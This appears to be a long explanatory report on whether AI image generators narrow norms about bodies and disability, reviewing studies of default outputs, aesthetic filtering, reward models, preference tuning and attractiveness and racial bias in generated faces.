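# AI-generated images of beauty and disability, and whether they narrow norms about bodies

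## What the claim says and what its terms mean

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E are among the best known. Many prompts for a picture of a person specify almost nothing about that person's appearance, so the program has to fill in features such as age, weight, skin, hair and whether the person has a visible disability. Its default output is what it shows when the prompt leaves such a feature unspecified.

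The prompt "A photo of a woman" typically produces a picture of someone young and slim, with clear skin and a symmetrical face. Delaney Thibodeau, who studies kinesiology at the University of Toronto, tried nearly this wording with colleagues on three generators. According to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*, their 120 pictures of women and men included no woman over 40 and nobody with a physical disability. The prompt "A photo of a disabled person" typically produces a picture of a wheelchair user. In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) gave that prompt to 17 generators, and wheelchairs predominated in the results from every one.

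Critics of these systems claim that as generated pictures spread through advertising, websites and social media, the public will come to see a smaller range of bodies as normal or acceptable. Thibodeau told University Affairs, "It is really going to narrow down what people view as attractive, acceptable."

### The four links of the claim

The claim joins four statements, and each needs its own evidence:

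1. Generators portray bodies narrowly.
2. People see many of the resulting pictures.
3. Seeing them changes individual viewers, for instance in how they feel about their own bodies or how they judge other people's.
4. Those individual changes add up to a different norm, shared across a population.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. For example, a generator may return a narrow range of pictures, but those pictures may be a small part of what people look at. Zoë Bisbing, a therapist in New York, similarly said in Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) that the thin ideal is getting thinner but that different body sizes are still easy to find on the street, at the beach and online.

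Seeing many pictures may also change people in one respect but not in another. PsyPost's *Repeatedly viewing underweight women doesn't alter women's body satisfaction* describes a trial in which women repeatedly viewed photographs of bodies of a particular size. Those who saw underweight women tended to give a computer avatar a thinner "ideal" body afterwards, but the researchers did not find that the photographs reliably changed the women's view of their own size.

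A change in many individuals need not change the norms they share. A thousand people could each feel a little worse about their own weight after an hour online, yet all still believe that everyone else finds ordinary bodies acceptable.

The Toronto study covers only how generators portray people. In the University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body images*, the researchers say that the impact of such pictures on self-esteem, motivation and body image still needs study. Thibodeau's wider argument includes a feedback loop in which generated pictures go online, later generators learn from them, and the range of portrayals narrows with each round. This loop would strengthen the case that narrow portrayals are common, but evidence of how they affect people would still be needed.

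### An early warning from a developer

OpenAI raised the concern in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* on 3 October 2023. A system card is a developer's account of a model's risks and the steps it took before release. Under the heading "Body Image", OpenAI reported that DALL·E 3 by default generated images of people who matched conventional ideals of beauty. It warned that such models could normalise unrealistic standards, foster dissatisfaction and reduce the representation of diverse body types. OpenAI also reported strong associations between blindness or deafness and particular objects. Its example images often showed blind people with covered eyes and deaf people with covered ears.

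The passage on body image gave no figures and listed no countermeasures. OpenAI had done more about race and gender. Pictures of people in an early trial had come out mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT, which rewrites users' requests before they reach the image model, to add more varied descriptions of people. OpenAI based its point about distress on older research into media and body image, including a 2008 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by Grabe, Ward and Hyde. The card therefore combined an observation about OpenAI's own system with an effect inferred from other media.

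DALL·E 3 is now an old system. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* announced a new approach that builds image generation into the GPT‑4o model, but people still worry that AI-generated images narrow beauty norms. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) began from the concern that generated content exaggerates the Western beauty norms that social media already promotes. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) warns of "reinforcing narrow beauty ideals at scale". By September 2026, mental health experts were telling Axios that a focus on extreme thinness was removing body diversity from screens, as fashion magazines had done in the early 2000s, and that invented influencers were making this worse.

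### Norms, ideals and what counts as normal

OpenAI says in a caption to a few sample pictures that they may promote unrealistic beauty standards "either as the ideal or as the norm". Much of the argument depends on the difference between an ideal and a norm.

Tankard and Paluck (2016), in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, define social norms as standards describing typical or desirable behaviour. A descriptive norm is what people believe is common. An injunctive norm is what people believe others approve of or, as Chung and Rimal put it in their review of the field, what others expect of them. Both can be wrong. Tankard and Paluck note that people attend to only some sources of information, and that their impressions rarely match the actual rates of behaviour around them. Pictures could add to this mismatch, since a steady supply of slim figures could lead someone to overestimate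 how many people are slim, even if the actual number stayed the same.

Researchers developed these ideas for behaviour, such as whether hotel guests reuse their towels. The ideas fit bodies less neatly, because a person can decide to reuse a towel and can sometimes lose weight, but cannot decide to be taller or to stop being blind. A norm about bodies works largely through how people expect others to judge them. Brooke Bennett, who directs a body-image laboratory at Clemson University, told Axios that viewers may know that a figure is artificial and still think that "people are going to expect me to look like that too". That is an injunctive norm, and it can put pressure on someone who does not share the standard.

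A body ideal is the appearance a culture presents as most desirable. *The Importance of Perceptual Experience in the Esthetic Appreciation of the Body* traces an ideal of extreme thinness in rich Western countries to family, fashion and above all mass media, and adds that the ideal body is also fit and muscular. People can admire an ideal that is far from most bodies without expecting anyone to meet it. For example, many people admire an Olympic swimmer's shoulders but don't expect their coworkers to have them.

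The ideal can move separately from what people regard as normal. Suppose people in a town believe the average woman wears a UK dress size 16, regard anything from 6 to 26 as normal, and consider size 8 ideal.

- The ideal drops to size 6 and nothing else changes. Many women may feel worse, but the town accepts the same bodies as before.
- The normal range slides down to run from 4 to 24. What looks average has shifted, and the range is as wide as it was.
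- The normal range shrinks to run from 6 to 18. Women who wear sizes 20 to 26 have dropped out of it. This is narrowing, the thing that critics of image generators predict.

Most instruments in this field record a single point on such a scale. Glauert, Rhodes and colleagues (2009), in *Body dissatisfaction and the effects of perceptual exposure on body norms and ideals*, had women judge which body looked most normal and which looked most ideal. Exposure to other bodies easily shifted both judgements. The gap between the two was larger among women who were more dissatisfied with their own bodies and had internalised the thin ideal more strongly. This is good evidence that "normal" and "ideal" are separate judgements and that both can shift, but it does not show whether the range of bodies the women considered normal narrowed.

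Ideas of the ideal body and the normal body are not wholly independent either. Bear and Knobe argue in *Normality*, and in an earlier version, *Folk Judgments of Normality*, that people's sense of what is normal reflects both the average and the ideal. If that is right, a thinner ideal could make people's idea of a normal body somewhat thinner, even if they know what the average is.

### Disability as a medical matter and as a social one

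People disagree about what a disability is, a question that does not arise for weight. In the medical model, a disability is a bodily limitation caused by a disease, injury or condition, and the right response is to treat or reduce it. The social model, which grew out of the disability rights movement of the 1960s and 1970s, separates impairment (such as being unable to walk) from disability, which it attributes to barriers and attitudes. If someone cannot climb the stairs to a library, a follower of the medical model looks for a way to help that person climb, while a follower of the social model asks for a ramp. Many people combine the two models, since a person can want both treatment and a ramp.

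The choice of a model of disability affects what a good picture would be. Lichtenberg and colleagues adopt the scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson's description of disability as a relationship between bodies and their environments, so they tested generators with everyday places and activities as well as bare portraits. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, draw on Ashley Shew's idea of technoableism, the assumption that technology ought to remove or correct disability. Someone who shares Shew's view might object to a picture of a disabled person gratefully receiving a device, even if the device is depicted accurately.

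Critics make two complaints about disability in generated images, and the remedies differ. The first is absence, meaning that disabled people do not appear unless the user asks for them. *How Body Standards are Embedded in Generative AI Image Models*, a talk at the re:publica conference, reported this in nine free generators, for fat people as well as disabled people. The second is stereotype, meaning that when the user does ask, the images use the same few signs to represent all disabled people. Absence could affect the descriptive norm by making disabled people seem rarer than they are, while stereotype could affect what viewers think disabled people are like. Adding a wheelchair user to every tenth picture would reduce the absence but might well deepen the stereotype.

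There is no simple target for how many disabled people a set of images should show. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite estimates that 16% of people worldwide have a disability, and that among American adults cognitive impairments (13.8%) are slightly more common than mobility impairments (12.2%). A photograph can show a wheelchair but usually can't show a cognitive impairment. In a perfectly representative set of pictures, therefore, fewer than 16% of the people would be visibly disabled, and viewers couldn't tell exactly how many had a disability.

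### Reading two measures of effect size

Studies on every part of the chain report their results with one of two numbers. Cohen's d measures the distance between two groups' averages, in units of the spread within the groups:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The correlation r measures how closely two quantities follow a linear relation, from −1 (one falls at a constant rate as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together at a constant rate). When one quantity is membership in one of two equal-sized groups, d converts to r by r = d / √(d² + 4). The table gives some values, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

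| Cohen's d | Share of the lower group that the average member of the higher group outscores | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 0.37 |
| 1.23 | 89% | 0.52 |

The last row comes from a real comparison in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026). The study used software trained on human ratings to score the attractiveness of generated faces and of photographs of real people. On one measure, the generated faces averaged 1.23 standard deviations higher, so a typical generated face scores above roughly nine in ten photographs.

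Two groups can overlap considerably even when d is large. The same researchers found that professional fashion models outscored generated faces by a d of 0.85 on one measure and 0.60 on another, yet 23% of generated faces scored above the median fashion model. The bell-curve assumption gives similar shares, about 20% for the larger gap and 27% for the smaller.

Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. Alvero and colleagues found correlations of 0.48 to 0.61 between their software's scores and ratings by people, which correspond to shares of 23% to 37%. They called the agreement only moderate, and therefore relied on the human ratings whenever they made claims about how attractive people find the faces. Neither d nor r measures how long an effect lasts.

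### How a generator makes a picture

Most current generators use diffusion or a close relative, flow matching. They are trained on captioned images, largely from the internet. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, used the public LAION collections, which contain hundreds of millions to billions of image-caption pairs. The training program adds random noise to an image, has a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy image and its caption, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It repeats this a vast number of times, at every level from slight noise to pure noise. The trained network can then estimate what to remove from a noisy image to bring it closer to an image that fits a given caption.

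To make a new picture, the program begins with random noise and the user's prompt. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that the network can use. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the cycle repeats, often a few dozen times, until a clear image remains. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the image to save computing power. Flow matching differs mainly in that the network learns the direction to move at each step from noise towards an image.

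Different static gives a different person, and no step looks up a typical woman or computes an average one. A perfectly trained network would produce people in about the same proportions as they appeared under similar captions in its training images. If most of the photographs captioned "woman" show young, slim women, most of the output will too. Developers then add their own steps. A common one, guidance, exaggerates the prompt's effect at each stage, which makes the pictures clearer but less varied. Some products rewrite the prompt, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3. Many developers also apply preference tuning, which is further training that pushes a generator towards images that people, or programs imitating their choices, score highly.

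## How training teaches image generators to favour attractive faces

People's taste enters a generator's training at several points. Suppose a wedding photographer posts a portrait of a bride on a website. The portrait could pass through a pipeline like this one, though developers differ in which steps they take:

1. A program copies the portrait and its caption from the website.
2. An aesthetic scorer, a program that predicts how much people would like a picture, gives the portrait a mark. Developers keep the pictures that score above a threshold.
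3. The generator learns from the pictures that remain.
4. People compare pictures from this generator or others and choose the ones they like best.
5. Those choices train a reward model, a program that gives any picture a score.
6. Developers tune the generator to produce pictures that score highly, or search for a high-scoring picture each time a user enters a prompt.

Preference tuning, the first option in step 6, is now common. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Harvey Mannering, Zhiwu Huang and Adam Prügel-Bennett checked the 18 generators on a popular leaderboard for models that anyone can download. Ten had gone through preference tuning by August 2026 and three had not. The documentation for the other five did not make clear whether they had.

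### The aesthetic filter

The non-profit organisation LAION assembled LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion image links and their descriptions, from archived web pages. Its founder, Christoph Schuhmann, then made the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which estimates how people would rate a picture out of ten if asked how much they like it. About 1.2 billion pictures with English captions scored at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on them. About 625,000 of these scored at least 6.5, and researchers often use that smaller set to refine generators.

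Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced whose ratings the predictor was trained on. About 60% of its training pictures came from an English-language photography contest site, where each picture had around 210 ratings. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%. Schuhmann said in a video that he chose the mix by his own "subjective taste".

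Contest voters judged each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes, and entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. The predictor treated all the marks as if they were on one scale, so it may have learned to give lower scores to pictures with an unpleasant mood.

To see who gets through the filter, Taylor and colleagues compared captions above and below the 6.5 threshold. They used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more or less often a word appears among the selected pictures than chance would predict:

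PMI = log (share of selected captions containing the word / share of all captions containing the word)

A value above zero means that the filter favours pictures with that word. Terms for women had the highest value of all the identity terms tested, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to be filtered out. The measure is relative, so two words can have the same value but appear in very different numbers of selected captions. "White" and "Latino", with their variants, both scored −0.95, but "White" appeared in 9,617 of the selected captions and "Latino" in 26.

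The bride's portrait therefore had a better chance of getting through than a portrait of the groom. Taylor and colleagues analysed captions and did not measure anyone's looks or weight, so their results don't show whether an attractive bride had a better chance than a plain one. They concluded that the predictor mostly measures photorealism. When Mannering and colleagues later edited features of a face, the predictor's score rose most with blond hair (r = 0.37), and general attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlations.

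It is also hard to know how much this filter affects current products, because developers have become more secretive about their training data. Stability AI describes the data for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, only in general terms, as varied and including synthetic and filtered public data.

### How choices become a score

Three of the best-known collections of human choices use different instructions. The Pick-a-Pic website shows visitors two pictures made from their own prompt and asks them to click the one they prefer. For the Human Preference Dataset, which trains the HPS family of reward models, people rank pictures following instructions that mention personal aesthetic appeal as well as image quality and fit to the prompt. For the collection behind the ImageReward model, people rate pictures on fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking them.

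A reward model R takes a picture and a prompt and returns a number. A common way to train it is to treat the difference between two pictures' scores as a prediction of which one people will choose:

probability that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that A is chosen. If A scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance is 73%. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

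Suppose people compare many pairs of equally sharp portraits and choose the better-looking face 60% of the time. The scores that best fit those choices put the better-looking face ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the data record only which picture people chose, not whether they chose it for the lighting or the cheekbones.

### Do people rank attractive faces as better pictures?

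Mannering and colleagues tested this with 47 participants. Each ranked 20 sets of four faces that the instructions described as AI-generated, though half were photographs of real celebrities. Some participants ranked the pictures by fidelity or quality, and the others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

Each set included two real photographs, neither of which contained errors from a generator, so a good judge of image quality should have had little reason to favour one over the other. Participants still tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when asked to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when asked to judge aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when they judged aesthetics (p = 0.028). Familiar faces had no significant advantage.

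These p-values show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they do not measure the size of the effect. The order of the tasks is also a weakness. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so placing a face first may have led some of them to rate it as more attractive. The researchers relate the result to the halo effect, people's tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities, although here participants would be crediting the picture instead of the person.

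The same choices can affect leaderboards, many of which use Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, a player gains points by winning, and gains more by beating a stronger opponent. The researchers used their participants' rankings to simulate 10,000 contests between generated faces with an average attractiveness rating of 67.9 and real photographs with an average of 34.1. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which in the usual Elo formula corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

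They then reversed the selection, so that the real faces were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7). The real photographs finished only about 12 points ahead, though the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. Under the fidelity instruction, the two sides nearly tied. The simulation shows that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, but the researchers chose the pairings to show this effect, and they say the simulation does not measure how distorted any existing leaderboard is.

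### What reward models give high scores to

If people's choices favour attractive faces, a model that imitates those choices should too. To test this, the researchers took 100 celebrity portraits and used an editing program to strengthen or weaken 40 features one at a time, which produced 16,000 pictures, all captioned "a photo of a face". They then calculated the correlation between the strength of each edit and the score each reward model gave the edited picture.

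| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby −0.58; oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young 0.56; oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face 0.47; chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose 0.49; chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes −0.39; wearing a necklace −0.34 |

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, or tied for the strongest, in every model except ImageReward. ImageReward's raters had the least encouragement to go by personal taste, so the exception fits the theory that instructions matter. The researchers also tested CLIP, a program that measures how well a picture matches a text and was not trained on people's preferences. Attractiveness was not among CLIP's five strongest correlations. Several of the reward models are adapted versions of CLIP, so their higher scores for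 attractive faces probably came from the human choices used to train them.

Editing a face to make it more "attractive" may also make it younger, smoother or better lit, so the researchers also scored unedited photographs. They used HPSv3, the only one of the five scoring models trained partly on real photographs. In two collections of faces, its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels, so attractiveness is associated with about 12% of the variation in scores. When the researchers used a statistical method that gradually discards the less useful predictors, "attractive" remained in the analysis far longer than the other 39 features.

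Reward models can prefer an attractive face even when the picture has visible errors. In one comparison, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, for an attractive face. They then gave a blurred copy to GPT-Image-2, a 2026 model from OpenAI, and asked it for an unattractive one. The Stable Diffusion picture had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, but all four reward models they tested gave it the higher score.

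### Optimising a picture against its score

Developers can use a reward model in two main ways. Preference tuning changes the generator's own parameters, so it affects every picture the generator makes from then on. Noise optimisation leaves the generator alone and changes only the random noise from which one picture starts. The aim is to find

ε* = the noise ε that maximises R(G(ε, p), p)

Here p is the prompt, G is the generator and R is the reward model. G(ε, p) is the picture G makes from noise ε and prompt p. R scores that picture against the same prompt, and a program searches for the noise whose picture scores highest. The program starts with ordinary random noise, makes a picture, scores it, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change and repeats. An extra term in the calculation keeps the noise from drifting too far from ordinary random noise.

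Optimizing a generated picture to raise its score from a reward model should ideally make it clearer and closer to the prompt. Mannering and colleagues tested this with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" on 5,000 pictures for each of three generators, using HPSv2.1 as the reward model. A separate program trained on human labels estimated attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. Average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps on PixArt-α, and from 0.49 to 0.69 on SDXL-Turbo. The reward score also rose, even though the pictures matched the prompt less well.

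In a smaller test with 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 changed the other way, according to a classifier. Most faces stayed in the same age group, but nearly all the rest became younger.

Preference tuning had similar effects. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a simpler face generator with PickScore. In both cases, predicted attractiveness rose over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger and more often female. The spread of attractiveness scores also fell. This is the closest any of these results comes to showing that the pictures themselves narrowed, but part of the fall is an artefact, because the predictor's scale stops at 1 and scores bunch together as they approach it.

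### Correcting the scores

The same team tested a correction. Their goal was a score that depends on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. Let S be a picture's original score and A the predicted attractiveness of the face. The corrected score Ŝ is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

A negative β₀ takes points away from more attractive faces, and β₁ shifts all the scores by the same amount. A program chooses both values to make the following quantity as small as possible:

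‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term grows as the corrected scores move away from the originals. The second contains the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

The researchers chose the values using 1,000 pictures from each generator and tested them on another 9,000. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored by HPSv3, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. These two correlations imply that the correction lowers a picture's score by about 0.25 standard deviations for each standard deviation by which the face is more attractive than average, which removes about three quarters of the original slope. The corrected scores still correlate at about 0.97 with the old ones, so a reward model can lose most of this bias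 and still rank pictures in nearly the same order.

The correction had similar effects across four reward models and five generators, whose original correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Correlations this modest can accompany a jump from 0.15 to 0.87 under optimisation because optimisation searches for whatever raises the score. If making a face prettier is an easy way to raise it, optimisation will favour prettier faces repeatedly, even though looks explain little of the variation in scores among ordinary pictures.

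The team corrected the scores of existing pictures but did not tune a new generator with them, so the effect on what users would see is unknown. The correction also covers only faces and depends on the attractiveness predictor, which has its own biases. Asking raters to judge fidelity instead of taste would reduce the problem earlier in the pipeline, although the user study suggests that some of it would remain.

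### Sexualised women and whiter faces

Optimising for a high score changes more than attractiveness. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, applied noise optimisation to three generators, using several reward models. Their prompts for this test named a person's race and gender and an ordinary activity, such as holding a phone. They used one program to flag pictures as unsafe for work and another to measure how much of the visible person was bare skin.

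Optimising for PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men, although the prompts did not ask for undressing. This may be partly because PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous visitors to a website, who wrote their own prompts and clicked on the pictures they liked.

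A second test examined race. The researchers found starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt was only "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised that noise for high scores and checked whether the person's apparent race changed. Among pictures that began with a non-White person, 89% ended with a White one under HPS, 76% under ImageReward and 36% under CLIP. Pictures that began with a White person nearly always still showed one at the end. When the researchers optimised for low scores instead, non-White subjects mostly kept their apparent race.

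The classifier used CLIP to compare each face with photographs of people who had stated their own race, so errors in CLIP could affect the exact percentages. But a faulty classifier alone would not easily explain why raising and lowering the score had contrasting effects. The effect on gender varied with the scorer. Optimising for ImageReward turned 39% of women into men, whereas Mannering and colleagues found that HPSv2.1 made faces more feminine.

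Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. For occupations, the reward models' preference for a male or female face followed the share of women in that job in the United States. The researchers interpret this as a reward for looking typical. Such a reward would tend to work against people with uncommon bodies, but the researchers did not test weight or disability.

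### Do scorers respond to the person or to the editing?

Xu (2026) argues in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* that many audits of this kind go wrong because they compare artificial pictures. A program that changes a person's skin may also change the lighting or introduce flaws, and the scorer may be responding to those. Xu tested four scorers (the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2). Xu lightened or darkened only the skin in a picture, by up to 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale, and compared the results with the original.

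On 54 generated pictures, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin. Choosing the highest-scoring of four versions darkened the skin by about one step on the six-step scale that dermatologists use. On 210 photographs of real faces, this effect disappeared. The LAION predictor and PickScore both gave their highest scores to skin tones at or near the original, and lower scores to lighter or darker versions. The LAION predictor slightly favoured lighter skin in these photographs, but this effect was about a sixth the size of the opposite one on generated faces.

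Xu then made the same change to everything except the skin. The two scorers penalised this about as much, so they were reacting to the alteration and not to skin as such. Xu calls this a fidelity preference, but it does not hold for every scorer or alteration. ImageReward showed only weak signs of it, HPSv2 barely responded to the changes, and PickScore gave higher marks to strongly blurred pictures. Some results from generated faces reversed on real ones, while others only shrank or vanished.

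Bias about body size was even harder to measure. Xu widened or narrowed the torsos in 54 generated pictures by up to 20%, and three of the four scorers rated the original highest. Stretching a torso also distorts the picture, so this result doesn't establish a preference for average bodies. Within each set of versions, the score had a correlation of −0.40 with distortion and 0.004 with body width. Xu concludes that warping pixels is not a valid way to measure bias about body type. Redrawing the person with a generator would not solve the problem, because it may also change the face, clothes or background.

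A better test would use photographs of real people with different builds. Xu tried this with 62 athletes. Two scorers' marks varied with body shape, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after allowing for height, sex and sport. Allowing for sport matters because weightlifters, for example, have unusual builds and also appear in unusual settings. The pilot was so small that it could easily have missed a real preference.

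### How much of the earlier evidence survives

Xu's objection does not apply to the user study, in which people ranked pictures, or to the correlation of 0.35 between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness, because both used real, unedited photographs. These two results are the best evidence that raters favour attractive faces and that at least one reward model does the same.

The correlations from edited portraits, including the −0.58 for "chubby" faces, are more open to the objection that the scorer was responding to the editing itself. Mannering and colleagues edited each feature in both directions, so a scorer that marked down every change equally would show almost no correlation. The objection holds only if edits towards a heavier face looked worse than edits towards a thinner one. That is possible, since the editing program was trained on celebrity portraits, which may include few heavy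 faces. The evidence that reward models penalise facial fat is therefore suggestive, and there is almost no evidence about the rest of the body.

The optimisation results depend less on this dispute, because critics of image generators are worried about generated pictures, which are what the optimisation produced. If a scorer favours a rendering flaw that happens to come with prettier or paler faces, the user still gets the prettier or paler face. Xu's finding matters more for the claim that the scorers would judge photographs of real people in the same way. Xu also says the skin-lightness results neither confirm nor refute the racial differences that Abdel Magid and colleagues found, because changing someone's skin tone does not change the other features by which people perceive race.

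None of this shows how much each step adds to the attractiveness of faces in a finished product. Alvero and colleagues, who measured the attractiveness gap in 27 generators, note that developers change the data, filtering, tuning and architecture together from one release to the next. Preference tuning is probably not necessary for a shift towards attractive faces. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that faces from neutral prompts leaned towards unattractive in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but came close to attractive in version 3.5, though only for women. Mannering and colleagues list the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 as having had no preference tuning. The training data may explain the shift, but Stability AI has not published enough about the data to tell.

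### The missing experiment on disability

No published study appears to isolate the effect of filtering or preference tuning on images of disabled people. Tian and colleagues compared SDXL with DALL·E 3, whose developers had taken different steps to improve how the models represent people. But the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what caused any differences in their images.

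Tuning could plausibly make disability stereotypes worse. Lichtenberg and colleagues found that pictures with wheelchairs or blindfolds got the highest CLIP scores for matching a prompt about disability. PickScore and HPSv2 build on CLIP, so they might favour the same pictures, and a generator tuned to score well on them might draw even more wheelchairs. This remains a guess until someone compares how often wheelchairs appear before and after tuning.

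*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) follows gender and ethnicity through every stage of tuning a video generator, from human choices to the tuned model. The researchers wrote 336 prompts about everyday activities such as baking and fishing, most of which named the person's ethnicity. They found that the human choices favoured White people, reward models trained on those choices amplified the preference, and tuning with those models carried it into the videos. Changing the mix of people in the preference data could steer the tuned generator's output. The same design would work for disability, using some prompts that mention it and some that don't, and including disabled people among those who label the results.

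## The faces and bodies that generators produce by default

Alvero and colleagues gave the same prompts to 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Midjourney v8 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2. A typical prompt asked for a picture of a Korean female pharmacist, facing the camera with her whole face visible. They combined 14 terms for race, ethnicity or nationality with two for sex and eight occupations, and asked for five pictures of each combination. In further runs they left out one kind of term to see what the generators produced by default. No prompt mentioned beauty or looks. They compared the 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 faces from photographs of real people.

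### Scoring a face

Alvero and colleagues measured how attractive faces were by asking people and by using a program that imitates people's ratings.

Two of the researchers' three programs learned from photographs that people had rated for attractiveness. One used SCUT-FBP5500, a collection of Asian and White faces rated by people in China, and the other used MEBeauty, a multi-ethnic collection. The third, SwinFace, learned to label features of celebrities' faces, including whether they are "attractive". The researchers used it only as a check.

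The SCUT program's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings on photographs not used to train it. On the mix of real and generated faces that Americans rated for this audit, the correlation was only 0.48, just under the minimum of 0.50 that the researchers had set in advance. The programs also gave conflicting results for gender, with the SCUT program scoring generated men slightly higher than generated women and the MEBeauty program scoring women higher by nearly a standard deviation.

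### How large the gap is

The average gap between generated faces and photographs was 1.23 standard deviations with the SCUT program, 0.94 with MEBeauty and 0.43 with SwinFace. On both main programs, faces from 24 of the 27 generators scored higher than the photographs by a statistically significant margin.

The human ratings are easier to interpret. The researchers recruited 550 American adults to rate 1,374 of the faces from 1 to 7, and each face received about 20 ratings. The volunteers saw only an oval cut-out of each face, so hair, clothes and background could not affect their ratings. The photographs of real people averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with at least ten rated faces averaged higher, by between 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) and 2.06 points (GPT Image 1.5).

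Sexual interest does not seem to explain these ratings. Men who said they were attracted to women rated generated men 0.85 points above photographed men, and women attracted to men rated generated women 1.37 points above photographed women. When asked afterwards, the volunteers could generally tell which faces were generated, so the high ratings probably did not depend on mistaking the faces for real people.

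Professional fashion models are a harder comparison, and they outscored the generated faces on average. Overall, 23% of generated faces scored higher than the median fashion model, compared with 37% of faces from prompts that asked for a woman. One system, Playground 2.5, had a higher average than the fashion models on both main scoring programs. Only programs, not human raters, scored the faces in this comparison.

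The effect of a generated face therefore depends on what it replaces. Replacing the professional models in a clothing catalogue with generated people may make the faces slightly less attractive on average, while replacing the staff photographs on a dental clinic's website will probably make the faces much more attractive.

### Why people and programs disagree about newer generators

The attractiveness gap between generated faces and photographs is shrinking in the programs' scores but not in the human ratings. The table shows the gap on both measures for some of the systems. The middle column is Cohen's d averaged over the three programs, and the last column is the gap in human ratings, in points on the 7-point scale.

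| Generator | Gap according to programs (d) | Gap according to people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |
| Nano Banana 2 | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.02 | 0.34 |

Between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney, the gap between generated faces and photographs fell by more than half in the programs' ratings but rose by two thirds in people's ratings. The programs found no gap for three recent systems, Google's two Nano Banana models and xAI's Grok Image, but people still rated those systems' faces significantly higher than the photographs.

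Chance explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Each generator contributed only 19 to 59 rated faces, and the small fall in the human gap between OpenAI's two models is within the margin of error. The rise from Midjourney v6 to v8 is larger than chance would easily explain, because the 95% confidence intervals (0.64 to 1.30 and 1.37 to 1.87) do not overlap.

Alvero and colleagues suggest that scoring programs trained on photographs may miss some of what makes newer generated faces appealing, though they did not test this. Another possibility is that people rate faces lower for small flaws, such as waxy skin or mismatched eyes, that the programs ignore. In that case, an older generator could get high scores from the programs for faces that people find off-putting, and people's ratings would rise as the flaws disappeared. Stable Diffusion 3 fits this pattern, but it is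 only one system.

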